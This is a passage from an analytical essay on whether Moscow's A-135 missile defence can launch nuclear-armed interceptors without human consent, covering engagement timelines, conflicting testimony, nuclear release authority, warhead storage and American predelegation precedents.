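The commander no longer has to launch early enough for an intercept in space, so he can watch an approaching object for longer before he fires. But he has much less time to act on what he has learned. A warhead crosses the 53T6's certified intercept heights, from 30 kilometres down to 5, in about nine seconds, or slightly longer with air resistance.

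The loss of the earlier layer also makes hesitation more dangerous. When both interceptors were in service, a commander who doubted that an object was a warhead could withhold the 51T6, wait for the atmosphere to separate warheads from decoys, and still fire the 53T6. With only the 53T6 left, a delay of a few seconds could let a warhead through.

Russia may bring back a longer-range layer. Podvig has reported talk of a new missile to replace the 51T6. The *Blog archive* of the site Russian strategic nuclear forces lists tests of missile defence interceptors from late 2020 to December 2022, but the listed titles do not show which layer the tests were for.

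### The Pershing-2 timetable

A 1985 Soviet memo, which Podvig published from the Katayev archive of Soviet documents, required the A-135 to handle up to 35 Pershing-2-type missiles and one or two intercontinental missiles. As with the A-35, officers would have had only seven to ten minutes after detecting a Pershing-2 to warn the leadership, order combat mode, find the target and intercept it. They would have had perhaps 25 minutes for an intercontinental missile.

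The final descent of a Pershing-2 warhead would have taken about as long as that of an intercontinental one, because missiles of shorter range come in more slowly. A warhead on a minimum-energy trajectory of 2,000 kilometres arrives at roughly 4 kilometres per second and about 40 degrees to the horizontal. It takes about 26 seconds to descend from 100 kilometres to 30, the same as the intercontinental warhead in the table. The Pershing-2 reduced the time before that descent, when officers would have been consulting one another and asking for authority.

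Its warhead could also manoeuvre on the way down. The A-135's computers predict where an interceptor should meet a target, but early predictions are less useful if the target turns. Between 1984 and 1987 engineers reworked the system to track manoeuvring warheads. An officer who consented on the basis of an early track would have been approving an intercept before the computers had settled where and when it would happen. Giving separate consent for each target would have been harder still with up to 35 of them.

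### Which decisions fit

An intercontinental attack leaves ample time for a person to order combat mode, provided that the early-warning system works and someone with authority can be reached. A Pershing-2 would have left little time, but the order would still have been possible, especially if leaders had agreed beforehand on what to do. A person could also give a single consent to launch against the whole attack during the minutes when the Don-2N is tracking the incoming objects. There is almost no time to judge each target after the atmosphere has separated warheads from decoys, and aborting a 53T6 in flight is even less practical.

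Time pressure is a good explanation for why the designers automated so much of the engagement, but it does not prove that the system could fire without anyone's consent. The designers could have required one approval several minutes before impact and automated the rest. In TASS's *Moscow’s missile defense provides protection from any current, future missiles*, Grabchuk describes the system's wartime task as "automatically eliminating" warheads that threaten Moscow, a description that would be accurate with or without such an approval.

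The rule could even have made the city harder to defend. Soviet leaders might have required an officer's consent at a point where a slow answer would let a warhead through, because they worried more about an unauthorized nuclear explosion over their capital.

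## The reports of full automation and what they can support

The most explicit claim that the A-135 can authorize its own launches comes from Mikhail Khodarenok, a Russian military commentator. He told the state news agency Sputnik that the system is "completely autonomous, including target acquisition, locking, authorization of the interceptor launch and its aiming". Sputnik published the remark in *Always on Guard* on 30 March 2017, the fiftieth anniversary of the Soviet missile defence forces.

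Generals and engineers who worked on the Moscow systems have called them automatic too. The table sets their claims beside Khodarenok's.

| Speaker | Position | System | Claim | Consent to launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khodarenok | Commentator | A-135 | Completely autonomous | The system authorizes the launch |
| Derkach | First deputy commander, Space Forces | A-135 | The radar's control system operates automatically once the General Staff authorizes it | Not mentioned |
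| Grabchuk | Commander, missile defence forces | A-135 | In wartime the system automatically eliminates warheads | Not mentioned |
| Votintsev | Commander, missile and space defence forces, 1967–86 | A-35 | Fully automated | Not mentioned |
| Penchukov | Head of the institute that modelled the A-35 | Probably A-35 or A-35M | The combat cycle ran without operating staff intervening | Not mentioned, though perhaps implied |
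| Troshin | Veteran and biographer of Kisunko | A-35M | Fully automated, centralized combat control | Not mentioned |

Only Khodarenok mentions authorization, and it is unclear how he knew about it. Sputnik introduces him as a military expert but doesn't give a rank or say whether he worked on the A-135.

### What Khodarenok may have meant

In Sputnik's outline of an engagement, the early-warning system reports a launch, Russian leaders then have time to decide whether to strike back, and "at the same time, the combat mode is activated on the A-135". The article does not identify who activates it.

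The outline is consistent with Khodarenok's remark about autonomy if a commander activates combat mode and computers then find the targets, authorize each launch and guide the interceptors. It is equally consistent if a computer activates combat mode as soon as the alert arrives. The two statements may also come from different people, because the outline is in the reporter's words and only the remark is a direct quotation.

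"Autonomous" may also have a narrower meaning here than an English reader would assume. General V. M. Smirnov, who commanded Russia's missile and space defence forces from 1992 to 2001, uses the same word in Pozdeev's volume when he writes that the force's weapon complexes function autonomously, hundreds or even thousands of kilometres from command posts and cities. He evidently meant that a station could work on its own, far from help, since the complexes were well staffed. When Votintsev planned the new force in 1967, its basic unit was a department of 40 to 60 officers, with four shifts of combat crew.

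Khodarenok may likewise have meant that the A-135 can find and attack a target without relying on any other installation. Authorization would then come from inside the system, but an officer at its own command post might be the one who gives it.

"Authorization" is ambiguous as well. In a Soviet MiG-29 fighter, the letters ПР, short for *пуск разрешён* ("launch authorized"), light up when the computer determines that the target is in range and the missile is ready, but the pilot still has to fire. If Khodarenok meant this kind of signal, he was describing a calculation, and an officer might still have had to act on it.

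His original Russian words might settle the question, but only the English version seems to be public. Even a Russian quotation would need checking, because Ostapenko told Malashevich in an interview that M. Pervov, who had written a history of Soviet missile defence, had printed "quotations" from their conversations that did not match anything Ostapenko had said.

Sputnik's article is careless about history. It attributes the first failures of System A to computers too weak to calculate a trajectory accurately, whereas Ostapenko blames an ineffective charge and broken components. It also dates the A-35's entry on combat alert to September 1971, although Votintsev says even its trial operation began in 1972. These mistakes are presumably the reporter's. Khodarenok himself acknowledged weaknesses in the system, telling Sputnik that it could stop only a limited number of warheads in a massive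 strike and that an enemy could obtain the coordinates of its silos.

### Copies and independent accounts

Other websites have reused the article, which makes its account look better supported than it is. SpaceWar reprinted the whole text on 4 April 2017 and credited Sputnik. *A-135 / ABM-3*, a reference page on the American site GlobalSecurity, repeats several of the article's sentences without credit, including the oddly worded claim that the system "has been modernized for several times".

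Votintsev's claim is independent of Sputnik's. His memoirs first appeared in a Russian military history journal in 1993, and the 2019 volume draws on them. But his claim concerns only state trials of a partial A-35 system, with one Dunai radar, three firing complexes and a reduced command-computing centre, against a missile with a single warhead. He adds that the system could not deal with a missile that carried several warheads.

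Votintsev used the word *avtomatizirovannaya*, which Russian engineers often apply to a system that people remain part of. They often call a machine *avtomaticheskaya* if it works without people. By adding "fully", Votintsev may have meant that nobody needed to take part, but he may equally have meant that computers supported every stage of the work.

Officers also exaggerate. According to *A-135 / ABM-3*, Colonel Andrei Cheburin, a senior Aerospace Forces commander, told a Russian radio station in November 2015 that the interceptors' "homing system" ensured "100 percent acquisition and destruction" of ballistic targets. The 53T6 does not home in on its target, because the Don-2N radar steers it by radio. "Homing" may be a mistranslation, since the Russian word *navedenie* covers guidance of any kind, but the "100 percent" is less likely to be a translator's error. An officer who exaggerates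 the system's accuracy may be just as unreliable about its automation.

### What outsiders can observe

Foreign observers have had little trouble finding the system. *Soviet A-135 ABM System Locations* provides a map file of the sites that anyone can download. In February 2018, after the defence ministry announced an interceptor test, DFRLab compared Russian television footage with satellite images and confirmed that the launch took place at Sary-Shagan.

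It has been much harder to learn what happens inside the installations. Published counts of the interceptors differ. *A-135 / ABM-3* mentions unconfirmed reports that 51T6s stayed in their silos after their official withdrawal, and others that the whole system stopped operating in December 1997. It also describes a test in which one launcher fired two short-range interceptors within two hours, although observers saw no reloading equipment nearby. The ABM Treaty banned automatic reloading, so American analysts had a strong reason to find out how the second missile got into the launcher. They could time the launches, but no explanation has emerged.

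A rule about consent would be even harder to observe, because it need not leave any physical trace. The silos and radars in satellite photographs would look the same under any rule. Even a film of the control room might mislead. An officer who pressed a launch button during a test might be following a range-safety rule that did not apply in war. If nobody pressed anything, a commander might have consented before filming began.

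Precise timing could reveal a little more. People need at least a few tenths of a second to react to a signal, so if an interceptor always launched within a hundredth of a second of the computer choosing a target, nobody could have approved that target separately. But an officer could still have approved the whole engagement minutes earlier, and outsiders cannot see when the computer chooses a target.

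Foreign satellites might also detect the Don-2N's change from low power to full power, which would show roughly when combat mode began. Analysts could not tell from the radar's signal whether a general, a duty officer or a computer had ordered the change. Intercepted orders between the General Staff and the command post would be much better evidence, and the most likely place to find them is in declassified intelligence files.

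Soviet documents could also help if the right ones became public. The 1985 memo from the Katayev archive lists how many missiles the A-135 was supposed to stop, but doesn't show who had to approve the attempt. Votintsev mentions that in 1967 he and General G. P. Skorikov, head of operations on the air defence forces' main staff, agreed on requirements for organizing and standing combat duty. The equivalent rules for the A-135 would probably show what the duty crew had to do when an attack began.

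### No human decision at all

On the most extreme reading of these reports, computers switch the A-135 to combat mode when the early-warning alert arrives and then authorize every launch themselves.

Full automation would make most sense against a single missile launched by accident. Nobody in Moscow would be expecting it, and the country's leaders might be asleep or out of reach. The computers would also have the information they needed. In Sputnik's *Impenetrable Shield protects Moscow from Ballistic Missile threats*, a colonel commanding missile defence forces says that the Moscow defences have a direct link to the early-warning system. Ostapenko's plans for Argun show that designers had long wanted automation on this scale. Sputnik's 2017 outline mentions a decision by Russia's leaders about retaliation, but not one about interception.

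None of this shows that the computers have permission to act on an alert, since a data link can carry data to a duty officer as easily as to a computer. Derkach's account suggests they do not, because he told visitors that the General Staff authorizes automatic operation.

The A-35's record of false reports makes this reading even less likely. Tyurin's group made them much rarer, but the system's radars would still have reported a nonexistent missile once or twice a year. The A-135 receives its warning from different satellites and radars, which may be far more reliable. But commanders who remembered the A-35's false reports would have been reckless to let an alert automatically switch on a nuclear-armed defence.

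The evidence for this reading is weak. None of the men in the table claims that the A-135 enters combat mode by itself. Sputnik's sentence about combat mode supports the idea only because it doesn't say who gives the order.

### A person switches the system on

The testimony fits together better if a commander orders combat mode and the system then runs in *fully automatic mode*. Derkach describes the human order, and Khodarenok describes an automatic launch. Penchukov's remark suggests that the older system already worked this way. Grabchuk writes in DefenceTalk that the battle can last less than a minute, which would have given the designers a good reason to keep people out of its final stage. This would also explain how officers could honestly call the same system both automatic and under the General Staff's control.

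The evidence that a person switches the system on is better than the evidence that nobody has to approve the launch afterwards. Derkach's remark is fair evidence for a human order at the start. He was a serving general responsible for the forces that ran the radar, although his remark survives only in Weitz's paraphrase and concerns the radar's control system. For the A-135, the claim that the crew then has no say over the launch depends on Khodarenok alone, and his words may allow for an officer at the command post.

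If an officer at the command-computing centre had to press a button once, a few minutes before impact, to approve launches against the whole attack, Derkach, Grabchuk, Votintsev and Troshin could still have said everything they are known to have said. Only Khodarenok and Penchukov would need to have been mistaken or imprecise, and Penchukov was probably talking about the A-35. The evidence against a single human approval is therefore thin, even though it includes the most explicit statement anyone has made about the A-135.

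### A person can stop it

A crew with no duty to approve launches might still be able to prevent them. Whoever orders combat mode can presumably cancel the order while the Don-2N is still tracking the incoming objects, which may take several minutes. The crew could also shut down equipment, such as the Don-2N's transmitter. Every interceptor depends on the Don-2N for steering and probably for the order to detonate, so switching off the transmitter would probably prevent a nuclear explosion even after launch, if anyone acted within the few seconds available.

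People were certainly on hand to intervene. *A-135 / ABM-3* describes hundreds of engineers in officers' uniforms on duty at the sites around Moscow. The false attack report of 1978 showed that an engineer on the A-35 could stop data from leaving the corps command post. Officers who had watched these computers fail in tests would surely have wanted a way to interrupt them.

That makes it very likely that people could physically stop an engagement before launch, but it does not show that they were allowed to. None of the men in the table describes a control for cancelling a launch or a rule about when to use one. Many of the officers on duty may have been there mainly to keep the equipment running, as Tyurin's engineers were at Kubinka.

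Shutting down the radar would also be a crude way to stop a mistaken launch. Without the Don-2N's transmitter, the crew would lose control of every interceptor in flight, so during a real attack an officer who doubted one target would have to give up the defence against all the others. Stopping a single interceptor would require a separate command, and there is no evidence either way on whether the A-135 was designed with one.

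## Who could order an intercept, and where the warheads were kept

To set off a nuclear explosion, a Moscow crew would need working radars and missiles, nuclear charges on its interceptors, and nuclear release, which is permission from the competent authority to use a nuclear weapon. There is very little public information about the permission and somewhat more about the charges. Most of the information about the charges suggests that they are not normally fitted to the interceptors.

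### How a warning travels

The early-warning system and the Moscow defence developed together. In *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*, Podvig (2002) thinks the Soviet Union probably built its first two warning radars, at Olenegorsk on the Kola Peninsula and Skrunda in Latvia, mainly to alert the Moscow defence. Between 1973 and 1978 engineers connected the A-35's own long-range radars to the warning network, and the Don-2N joined it around 1989. The radar that guides the interceptors can therefore also supply the warning that the country's leaders would act on.

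According to Ryabikhin's *Russia’s NC3 and Early Warning Systems* (2019), the early warning system's main task is to inform the top political and military leaders. (NC3 stands for nuclear command, control and communications.) Its designers automated the messages as far as they could, and computers assign each warning a threat level and send it on. The designers first planned a visual channel for the satellites so that an operator could help judge what was happening, but they later removed it. They argued that highly qualified people had written the algorithm and kept testing it, whereas an operator had less training and might be in an emotional state.

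An operator still has a small part. He reports through a separate channel that an automatic warning has gone out, and he can argue that it is mistaken and should go no further. In weapons terminology, he is "on the loop". The warning does not directly cause anyone to fire, but this is the clearest explanation on record of why Soviet designers kept people out of a neighbouring system, which they did on principle as well as to save time.

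The Moscow command post probably receives the warning at about the same time as the leaders, including the defence minister. Ryabikhin describes early warning, missile defence and space surveillance as closely linked, and for years the same army-sized formation contained all three. It is unclear whether a high threat level changes anything at the command post before an order arrives.

A single missile might not produce such a warning. Podvig concludes from decades of Soviet building decisions that the early-warning system had to detect an attack large enough to threaten the country's ability to retaliate, but did not have to detect isolated launches or watch every area from which a missile might come. Yet the Moscow defence was supposed to handle isolated launches best. If the warning network missed one, the Don-2N might be the first to detect the missile, when it was three to nine minutes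 from the city on the published ranges, and the missile defence crew would have to alert the leadership. Russia has built new radars around its borders since Podvig wrote in 2002, so such a miss is probably less likely now.

Satellites would help, because Ryabikhin says they pinpoint a launch about a minute before the radars do. The gap should be several minutes for a missile fired from the middle of North America, because the curve of the Earth hides it from Russian radars early in its flight.

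### Who can release a Russian nuclear weapon

According to *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026), three people probably hold the "nuclear briefcases" that can authorize the use of Russian nuclear weapons: President Vladimir Putin, the defence minister Andrey Belousov, and the chief of the General Staff, Valery Gerasimov. Belousov or Gerasimov must co-sign an order from Putin before anyone can launch.

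According to Ryabikhin, the briefcase, called Cheget, is a portable terminal of Kazbek, an automated command system. The briefcase sends a special code to the command posts of the Strategic Rocket Forces, which operate Russia's land-based intercontinental missiles. The code counts as permission once it arrives from at least two terminals.

Under the rule Ryabikhin describes, the minister and the chief of the General Staff could apparently give permission without the President, but under the rule Kristensen and colleagues describe, they could not. The difference could matter if a stray missile were on its way and nobody could reach the President, because only the first rule would allow a release.

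Since December 2014 the orders have gone through a national defence centre, which has a separate section for the strategic nuclear forces. For about fifty years before that, the General Staff's central command post handled them. That fits Derkach's remark that the General Staff authorizes the Don-2N's automatic operation. The General Staff seems both to pass on nuclear release for the offensive missiles and to order the start of automatic operation around Moscow. The main unknown is whether the order to start automatic operation ever includes nuclear release.

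None of these accounts includes the interceptors in the release chain. Ryabikhin traces the codes only to the strategic forces (land-based missiles, submarines and bombers). Kristensen and colleagues write that the co-signature is needed before "any nuclear weapons can be launched", which would include an interceptor if they meant it literally. But they were discussing when Russia might strike an enemy and may not have had interceptors in mind.

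The codes could easily have reached the Moscow crews in the late 1990s, when the missile defence troops belonged to the Strategic Rocket Forces, whose command posts Kazbek serves. The troops have since moved to a different branch, which is now part of the Aerospace Forces. If they ever had a connection to Kazbek, they may have kept it after the move.

A code can unlock a nuclear charge as well as convey permission to use it. If the charge on a 53T6 had an electronic lock that needed a code from outside, the computers could launch the interceptor in any mode but could not set off the charge without that code. Without a lock, only the crew's orders would keep combat mode from leading to a nuclear explosion. Public descriptions of the 53T6 cover its engine, silo and radio link in detail, but leave open whether its charge had such a lock.

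### What the 2024 policy covers

Putin approved Russia's current policy on nuclear deterrence on 19 November 2024. The Russia Maritime Studies Institute's *Fundamentals of the State Policy of the Russian Federation* (2024) gives the Russian text with an informal English translation. Under paragraph 20, which is a single sentence, the President "makes the decision on the use of nuclear weapons". The paragraph has no exception for defensive weapons, for weapons used over Russian territory, or for cases in which there is no time for him to decide.

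Read literally, that provision means only the President may decide to use a 53T6 with a nuclear charge, because it is a nuclear weapon. Paragraph 16 supports this reading by listing centralized command over the employment of nuclear weapons among the principles of deterrence. The first condition for nuclear use in paragraph 19 also fits a missile intercept: Russia may use nuclear weapons if it has reliable information that ballistic missiles have been launched against its territory or its allies.

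But the policy is about deterring an enemy, and most of its text makes little sense for an interceptor. Paragraph 13 requires the nuclear forces to be able to inflict unacceptable damage on an adversary in any circumstances, whereas an interceptor damages an incoming warhead and perhaps the city underneath. Paragraph 17 lists land-based, sea-based and air-based nuclear forces. A silo outside Moscow is on land, but in Russian usage this is the ordinary list of offensive forces. The policy mentions missile defences only in paragraph 15, as dangers that an adversary might create for Russia.

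A Russian military lawyer could probably defend either reading. The literal one seems slightly better because the drafters could have written "strategic nuclear weapons" in paragraph 20 but chose the wider term, though they may not have considered the 68 old interceptors.

Even read literally, the policy leaves open when the President must decide. A President could make the decision on the use of nuclear weapons by approving an intercept while a warhead is on its way or, arguably, by signing an order years earlier that tells the missile defence command when it may fire. The principle of centralized command makes the advance order harder to defend, but no paragraph forbids it. The policy also dates from 2024, so it is poor evidence for what crews had to do in 1978 or 1995.

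### Three ways the crew could get permission

The strictest arrangement would require the President to release the interceptors separately for each attack. Paragraph 20 supports this if it applies to interceptors. The President would have time to do this against an intercontinental missile if the warning came early, because the briefcases are meant to let leaders decide within minutes. But the President would be deciding about retaliation at the same time, and that is the only decision leaders make in Sputnik's outline of an engagement. Two separate presidential decisions would have been hard to make against a Pershing-2, with seven to ten minutes between detection and impact.

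Leaders could save time by including nuclear release in the order for combat mode. They would decide once, the General Staff would pass on the order, and the crew would need no further permission. This arrangement fits Derkach's remark better than the others do, and it would explain how the system could be under central control and still run fully automatically after the order. It is also compatible with paragraph 20, since the President could be the one who approves the order. But Derkach was talking about a radar's control system, and he may have meant permission to track objects automatically, with permission to fire coming later and from someone else.

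The remaining possibility is predelegation, in which leaders give a lower commander permission in advance to use nuclear weapons under stated conditions. It has the best practical argument, because a stray missile might arrive when no leader is available, and a defensive explosion seems less likely than a strike on another country to start a war. American presidents accepted similar reasoning for some of their defensive weapons. But no known Russian document or statement by an officer supports predelegation for Moscow's defences, and Soviet leaders are generally thought to have been reluctant to give generals nuclear authority.

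The nearest Soviet parallel is Perimeter, a backup command system that entered service in 1986. Ryabikhin describes it as a way of launching surviving missiles after an attack has destroyed Kazbek and the ordinary chain of command. The commander of the Strategic Rocket Forces confirmed in 2011 that it existed and was on duty. So Soviet planners prepared to use nuclear weapons when their leaders might be dead. Most of what people say about how Perimeter works is rumour, as Ryabikhin admits. Perimeter was also meant for retaliation after an attack, whereas an interceptor has to launch before the warhead lands.

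Of the three, release bundled with combat mode best fits the limited testimony, though a single page of the A-135's duty rules could overturn that judgement. The arrangement may also have changed over time. Soviet leaders worried about Pershing-2s had a stronger reason to decide in advance than Russian leaders did after 1991, by which time the United States had destroyed those missiles under a treaty with the Soviet Union.

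The order to fit the warheads might also give the crew some advance permission to fire. Leaders who send nuclear charges to the silos in a crisis presumably expect that the crew may have to use them soon, and they could set the conditions for firing at the same time. The crew would then have a good deal of advance permission in a crisis but none in peacetime.

### The store at Borovsk

In 2017 Podvig cited the best-known report on the warheads, that they are not normally fitted to the interceptors. If so, he added, the military would store them at Borovsk-1, about 80 kilometres south-west of Moscow, until a period of heightened threat.

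Podvig cites one source for the claim that the interceptors stand without warheads, a 2011 article by Alexander Stukalin in the journal *Moscow Defense Brief* on the future of the Moscow system. He gives the location and the procedure only after the words "if that is the case", and he seems to have inferred them from how Russia generally handles such weapons. Writers who repeat all of it as established fact are expressing more certainty about the store at Borovsk than he did.

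Kristensen and colleagues (2026) reach the same estimate, noting in their table *Russian nuclear forces, 2026* that the warheads for the 53T6 are in central storage under normal circumstances. It is unclear whether their estimate is independent of Stukalin. They compare public sources with one another and, where possible, with private conversations with officials, so they may know more than they can print. They also warn that governments and analysts repeat each other's claims until an estimate looks better supported than it is, and that warning applies to the Moscow warheads too.

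Storing the interceptors' warheads away from the launchers would be normal Russian practice. Kristensen and colleagues count the interceptors among Russia's non-strategic and defensive weapons, and analysts have long thought that Russia stores the warheads for these weapons separately. Russia's strategic missiles, by contrast, carry their warheads all the time and can launch within minutes. In December 2024 Putin told defence officials that it was important to keep non-strategic nuclear forces "on constant alert". He may have meant only the launchers and their crews, or the warheads as well. Kristensen and colleagues have seen no sign since then that Russia normally keeps warheads on the launchers.

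It is harder to establish when the practice began. Specialists have mentioned a decision in the 1990s to take the nuclear charges off the interceptors, but the decision does not seem to be public. The closest thing to evidence is a pair of contradictory statements from February 1998, which the Jamestown Foundation's *Confusion Regarding Moscow’s Missile Defenses* recorded at the time. Colonel General Vladimir Yakovlev, commander of the Strategic Rocket Forces, said that the system needed minor modifications and that the "nuclear umbrella" over Moscow would then open again. Days later the defence minister, Igor Sergeyev, said that "there is not now and never will be a nuclear umbrella above Moscow".

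Sergeyev may have meant that the charges were already in storage and he intended to leave them there. He may have been reassuring people who disliked having nuclear weapons so close to their homes, or he may only have been objecting to the phrase. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, he also told a press conference that month that Russia was taking some of the interceptors off alert duty. This was a smaller step than removing every warhead, and it could have been an early stage in retiring the long-range 51T6.

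Yakovlev's remark about reopening the umbrella is in some ways more informative, because it suggests that the umbrella was closed at the time. It also fits unconfirmed reports that the whole system had stopped operating in December 1997. The Jamestown Foundation went further and suggested that perhaps only the radar, not the nuclear missiles, had ever gone on alert under the decree of February 1995. If that is right, the A-135 may have spent its first years of official combat duty much as the A-35 had spent its own, with working radars but no means of causing a nuclear explosion.

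### Designed for nuclear charges, or loaded with them

In June 2026 several Ukrainian news sites reported that Moscow still depends on nuclear-armed interceptors. Khomenko wrote that the system "still appears to rely" on them and that the sites around the city may hold dozens of missiles ready to launch. RBC-Ukraine's *Moscow still relies on Soviet-era missile defense system, media report* (2026) gave a similar account a day after the original. Both drew on the same analysis by Defense Express, a Ukrainian military outlet, so they count as one report.

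The Defense Express report and Podvig's can both be right. Defense Express was describing how the interceptors are meant to work, and a missile that needs a nuclear charge to destroy its target can still stand in its silo without one. "Ready to launch" is also ambiguous, because an interceptor can be fuelled, tested and connected to the computers while its charge is in a bunker 80 kilometres away. Satellite pictures of silo covers cannot show whether the charge is installed.

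An older article, the Jamestown Foundation's *Moscow’s BMD Cooperation Demands Do Not Seem Serious*, seems to disagree more directly. It states that the silo-based short-range interceptor carries a megaton warhead, citing a Russian aerospace defence journal from the spring of 2011, the same year as Stukalin's article. "Carries" may again describe the design. The yield is also doubtful, since most other accounts give about 10 kilotons, and the 53T6 can intercept as low as five kilometres, where a megaton explosion would severely damage the place the missile was defending.

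American officials agree that the warheads exist. The State Department's reports on Russia's non-strategic weapons include warheads for missile defence systems, according to Kristensen and colleagues. The researchers' own estimates, compared below, suggest roughly how many there are.

| Item in the 2026 estimate | Launchers | Warheads |
|---|---|---|
| 53T6 interceptors around Moscow | 68 | 68 |
| Coastal defence missiles | 64 | 39 |
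| S-300 and S-400 air defence | 744 | about 200 |

The Moscow figure was also 68 in 2025. The exact match between warheads and silos suggests that the analysts assumed one warhead per silo, which is reasonable when nobody outside Russia can count the warheads. Their table also lists 32 retired long-range interceptors, the number Soviet planners wanted in 1973, but Podvig counts only 16 that entered service. Kristensen and colleagues have low confidence in all their figures for defensive weapons, so 68 is not a reliable inventory.

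### Reports of conventional charges

If the interceptors no longer needed nuclear charges, firing them would not involve a nuclear release, and automatic firing would be much more ordinary. Several navies already have guns that can shoot down missiles without a person approving each burst. AIN's *Russia to Modernize Moscow Missile Defense* (June 2019) announced in its subtitle that the city's new defences would use conventionally armed interceptors and be ready in 2022. Sergei Shoigu, then defence minister, had given that completion date to a conference of senior officers, but the remarks AIN attributes to him do not mention what charge the interceptors would carry.

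Four years after that deadline, the 2026 estimate still lists the 53T6 as a nuclear weapon. Kristensen and colleagues think the A-135's successor, the A-235, may rely more on conventional charges or on hitting the warhead directly. It was expected to enter service at the end of 2025, but they have found no confirmation that it did. In 2017 Podvig knew of no evidence that Russia was developing the small guided vehicle that a direct hit requires.

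Most talk of conventional charges concerns these newer missiles. Hendrickx found a court document describing a July 2013 contract for a new long-range interceptor complex, Aerostat, with a missile called the 106T6. A conventionally armed Aerostat would replace the outer layer lost with the 51T6 and could enter service while the short-range missiles in the silos remained nuclear-armed.

There is very little evidence about which charge the modernized short-range missile, which sources call the 53T6M or PRS-1M, was built to carry. Russia's defence ministry announced that the missile had hit mock targets in tests in November 2017 and February 2018. After the second test, DFRLab noticed a similar missile container near the silos at Sofrino, so the new version may already be in service. The tests would have looked much the same whichever charge the missile was built for, because a 1963 treaty bans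 nuclear explosions in the atmosphere and even a missile designed for a nuclear charge would be tested without it.

A conventionally armed 53T6M is physically conceivable, since the test interceptor of 1982 passed about 50 metres from its target, close enough for fragments like the old V-1000's to reach it. Timing is the harder problem, because a 53T6 and an intercontinental warhead meeting head-on close at about 12.5 kilometres per second and cover 50 metres in four thousandths of a second. The charge would have to burst at almost exactly the right moment, triggered by a radio command from the ground or a new sensor in the missile. Its fragments would then have to break a warhead built to survive re-entry. Engineers would probably need to change the guidance, the software and the charge. They may have done so, but there is no good evidence of it.

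In late 2026, Moscow therefore most likely has up to 68 short-range interceptors, some perhaps modernized, which normally carry no nuclear charges but which crews can arm with them.

### Hours of work before the first automatic launch

When the nuclear charges are stored separately, people have to act before the system can use them, and no computer can bypass that step. Someone has to order the charges out of the store. Guards have to open it, drivers have to take the charges to five launch sites, and technicians have to open the silos and install them. Until they have finished, the A-135 could be fully automatic in every sense Khodarenok intended and still be unable to cause a nuclear explosion. If its computers fired at a flock of geese in peacetime, the interceptor would fall to the ground with no nuclear charge on board.

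How long the work takes is not public, so these figures are rough estimates. A convoy averaging 40 kilometres per hour would need about two hours to cover the 80 kilometres from Borovsk-1 to Moscow, and nearly three to reach Sofrino, about 30 kilometres beyond the city. The five sites have an average of 14 silos each. One team at each site would finish in seven hours if each missile took half an hour, or 28 hours if each took two.

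| Working time per missile | First interceptor armed | All interceptors armed |
|---|---|---|
| Half an hour | 2.5 to 3.5 hours after the convoy leaves | 9 to 10 hours |
| Two hours | 4 to 5 hours | 30 to 31 hours |

The working times are guesses, and the table leaves out loading the lorries and waiting for the order. More teams would shorten the work. The charges might also be closer than Borovsk. According to the notes to *Russian nuclear forces, 2026*, many regional stores are near the launchers they serve, and crews could receive the warheads on short notice. Even so, the fastest case in the table takes several times longer than the half-hour flight of an intercontinental missile, so a surprise attack would be over before the first charge was in place.

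Leaving the system unarmed is hard to square with its purpose. According to Air Recognition, its designers wanted it to protect the capital from a single accidental or provocative launch, and an accidental launch is the attack least likely to come with a day's notice. Podvig concludes that the military has little confidence in the system, since it would hardly disarm a defence it believed in. The leaders may instead have decided that a nuclear accident at one of the launch sites was more likely than a stray American missile, or that guarding 68 nuclear weapons in the suburbs cost too much. In each case, somebody would have weighed the automatic defence of Moscow against the danger of keeping it permanently armed and chosen to leave it unarmed.

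Keeping the warheads in storage protects against a false alarm only until they are fitted to the interceptors. Russian planners expect to fit them in a threatening period, when relations have broken down and an attack seems possible. After that, a false alarm could lead to a nuclear explosion, and the officers who received it would already be expecting an attack. They would also have good reasons to order combat mode early, because the Don-2N radar needs time to reach full power and Moscow could be destroyed if the order came too late.

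At that stage, the crews might already have passed two of the four points of authorization. The warheads would be on the missiles and the system would be in combat mode, perhaps for days. Only consent to launch and the power to abort would remain, and there is less evidence that the Moscow crews ever had these two than the others. The danger would continue even as the crisis eased, until someone decided it was over and ordered the technicians to remove the charges. A government that had just spent a week expecting a nuclear attack might wait before giving that order.

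## American rules on who may fire a defensive missile

The United States also built nuclear weapons to destroy attackers over its own territory, and it has declassified much more than Russia has about who could fire them. These records show what arrangements were possible and sometimes include officials' reasons for them. They are not evidence of what Soviet or Russian crews did.

### Advance permission against bombers

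In the early 1950s American planners feared a surprise attack by Soviet bombers. They chose nuclear warheads for air defence partly to make up for poor aim, as the designers of missile defences later did. In February 1955 a panel led by James Killian, president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, urged President Dwight Eisenhower to give the military "advance authority for the instant use of atomic warheads". According to the National Security Archive's *Deployments Had Dangerous Potential Because of Predelegation Arrangements* (2010), the panel argued that once radar had detected the bombers, officers might not have time to get permission and then fire.

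In April 1956 Eisenhower signed an authorization that let the military use nuclear weapons in air defence without asking him first. Bright (2012), in *The Heyday of Nuclear Air Defense*, quotes two of its conditions. An aircraft over the United States had to commit "a hostile act" or be "manifestly hostile in intent", so someone had to judge what the aircraft was doing.

General Earle Partridge, who commanded the country's air defences, evidently held this authority. He told a magazine in September 1957 that if a hostile aircraft was in the system he could use any weapon "without reference to anybody". He said he would not have to contact Washington first, though he expected to be on the telephone when the weapon went off. It is less clear how far down the chain of command the authority extended.

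Eisenhower was more cautious about using nuclear weapons for anything other than air defence. Between 1957 and 1960 he approved broader instructions for emergencies such as an attack on American forces abroad. He kept tightening the wording so that no commander would assume the authority "through accident or misinformation" (Burr, 2001, *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*). He wanted only six or seven top commanders to read the instructions. The Joint Chiefs of Staff told one of them that the new rules left the 1956 air defence authority unchanged, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic*.

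### Why defence seemed easier to delegate

In September 1964, McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to President Lyndon Johnson, explained the difference. *Memorandum From the President’s Special Assistant for National Security Affairs (Bundy)* summarized for Johnson the four emergencies covered by the instructions then in force.

| Emergency | Did commanders have to try to reach the President? |
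|---|---|
| Defence against a nuclear attack through air or space | Not if the delay would make it impossible to prevent the attack |
| Action against an imminent missile attack from the sea | Not if the delay would make it impossible to prevent the attack |
| Retaliation for a nuclear attack on the United States | Yes, they had to make every effort |
| Reply to a major assault on American forces abroad or at sea | Yes, they had to make every effort consistent with preserving their command |

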